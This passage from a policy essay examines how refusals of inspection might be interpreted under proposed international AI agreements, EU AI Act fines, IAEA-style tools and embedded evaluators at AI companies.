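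Those methods also require protecting innocent participants. Duelfer recalled junior Iraqi workers shaking with fear that they might contradict the government in front of its observers. He wanted private interviews and an offer of refuge for witnesses who needed it. He used to tell Washington that UNSCOM could make quick progress if it had 100 American residence permits to hand out. Scher and colleagues also propose offering asylum to people who report violations and canceling any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting.

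Even a well-designed device may reveal more than its owner expects. Daley points out that a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could show how fast a laboratory runs its experiments, and that faults in the chips could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Owners might then supply less data, which would leave inspectors less certain and make them ask for more access. An innocent owner could therefore have a good reason to refuse monitoring that it had accepted a year earlier.

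He proposes letting the inspected party check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, so that the party does not have to trust the inspectors. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tests, but he does not think this shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. Until someone shows that it can, an analyst should not assume that only a guilty developer would refuse the monitoring system.

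### How two AI proposals treat refusal

Scher and colleagues combine both remedies in their November 2025 draft agreement to halt work on superintelligence. A member with credible information about a suspected site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the agreement's Executive Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to admit the team, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The accuser and the host would both have to approve the inspectors, who could share only information relevant to the agreement. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

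The 24-hour limit is stricter than the timetable in the chemical weapons treaty. It would probably make moving thousands of chips difficult, although a cheat could erase computer logs within minutes. A refusal would be harder to interpret because the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory before it had any duty to open the site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, it takes a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection.

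The draft's confidentiality rules also have a large gap. The technical body that runs the monitoring would have to protect secrets, but it would also have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues include this requirement because they expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions. A third country could then credibly say it refused an inspection to keep its secrets from Washington or Beijing, which would make the refusal weaker evidence of a prohibited program.

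Their rule for monitored chips avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to decide whether the owner is guilty. If the technical body cannot establish that chips are not doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues compare such monitoring to the rule that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. An innocent owner could lose a lot of money while its chips were idle, but could start them again once the inspectors had an answer. The rule does not help with chips the inspectors have not found.

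The draft is less careful about force. It would allow a member to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort if there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of certain articles. Those articles do not include the one on challenge inspections, so refusing an inspection would not be enough by itself. But the draft does not specify how much a refusal should count towards "credible evidence". A member could also act first and have the Council review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent and attribute it to Iraq's non-compliance with inspections. The precedent is awkward because Iraq's weapons capability had mostly gone by then.

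Daley outlines a less demanding bargain. The United States and China could still carry out large training runs, but each would declare any run above an agreed size to the other in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. If the evidence suggested a violation, that body would ask for managed access. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

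Because declared runs would be legal, a developer would have less reason to hide one than under a ban. A refusal would still be ambiguous, because the same computers might serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the army. If the refusal did conceal a training run, the violation would be failing to give warning, and the run itself might be no more dangerous than a declared one. Agreeing on consequences in advance would help prevent a government from deciding during a crisis that a refusal justified war. Daley acknowledges that the bargain would appeal less to a government that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, since it would lose some of that lead by warning its rival.

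Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could make refusal a procedural violation, rather than presuming that the refusing party committed the suspected violation. This is safer because it allows a prompt penalty while inspectors keep looking for evidence of the program itself.

### Fines, reports and evaluators in practice

The European Union already has a procedural penalty of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models that fail to answer a formal request for information, give a misleading answer, or deny the Commission access to a model for evaluation. The Commission does not have to show that the model was dangerous. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined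 up to €600 million.

The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's main rules for these models, so a guilty developer cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing, though it might avoid detection. An innocent developer that refuses risks a fine it would not otherwise face. If the Commission uses the power consistently, innocent developers should refuse less often, which would make any refusal more suspicious. The Commission must also state the purpose of each formal request, which makes it easier to tell an objection to one irrelevant question from a general unwillingness to answer. Outsiders may still learn little, because the Commission could be as discreet about a refusal as it was about OpenAI's report on the wiki incident.

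No international body comparable to the IAEA can demand information from AI developers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 methods the IAEA uses. One would be a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the agency. She thinks developers might accept this more readily than publication, but rates it as hard to achieve for now because it would need a central body with the power to demand such inventories. Voluntary reports would be easier to arrange, but she notes that they depend on developers' willingness to provide them.

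California's law on frontier models requires the largest developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, though it does not require an outside audit. A developer that used no outside evaluators has to say so, which makes it harder to leave the matter unclear by staying silent.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These promises are voluntary, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would place embedded auditors in selected high-risk organisations. A company that chooses its own evaluators can choose people unlikely to cause trouble. But if it has agreed in advance what they may see, shutting them out of one project would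 be informative because it would break with the company's own practice. Such a change would be easier to detect if evaluators could publicly report a denial of access without revealing what the project was.
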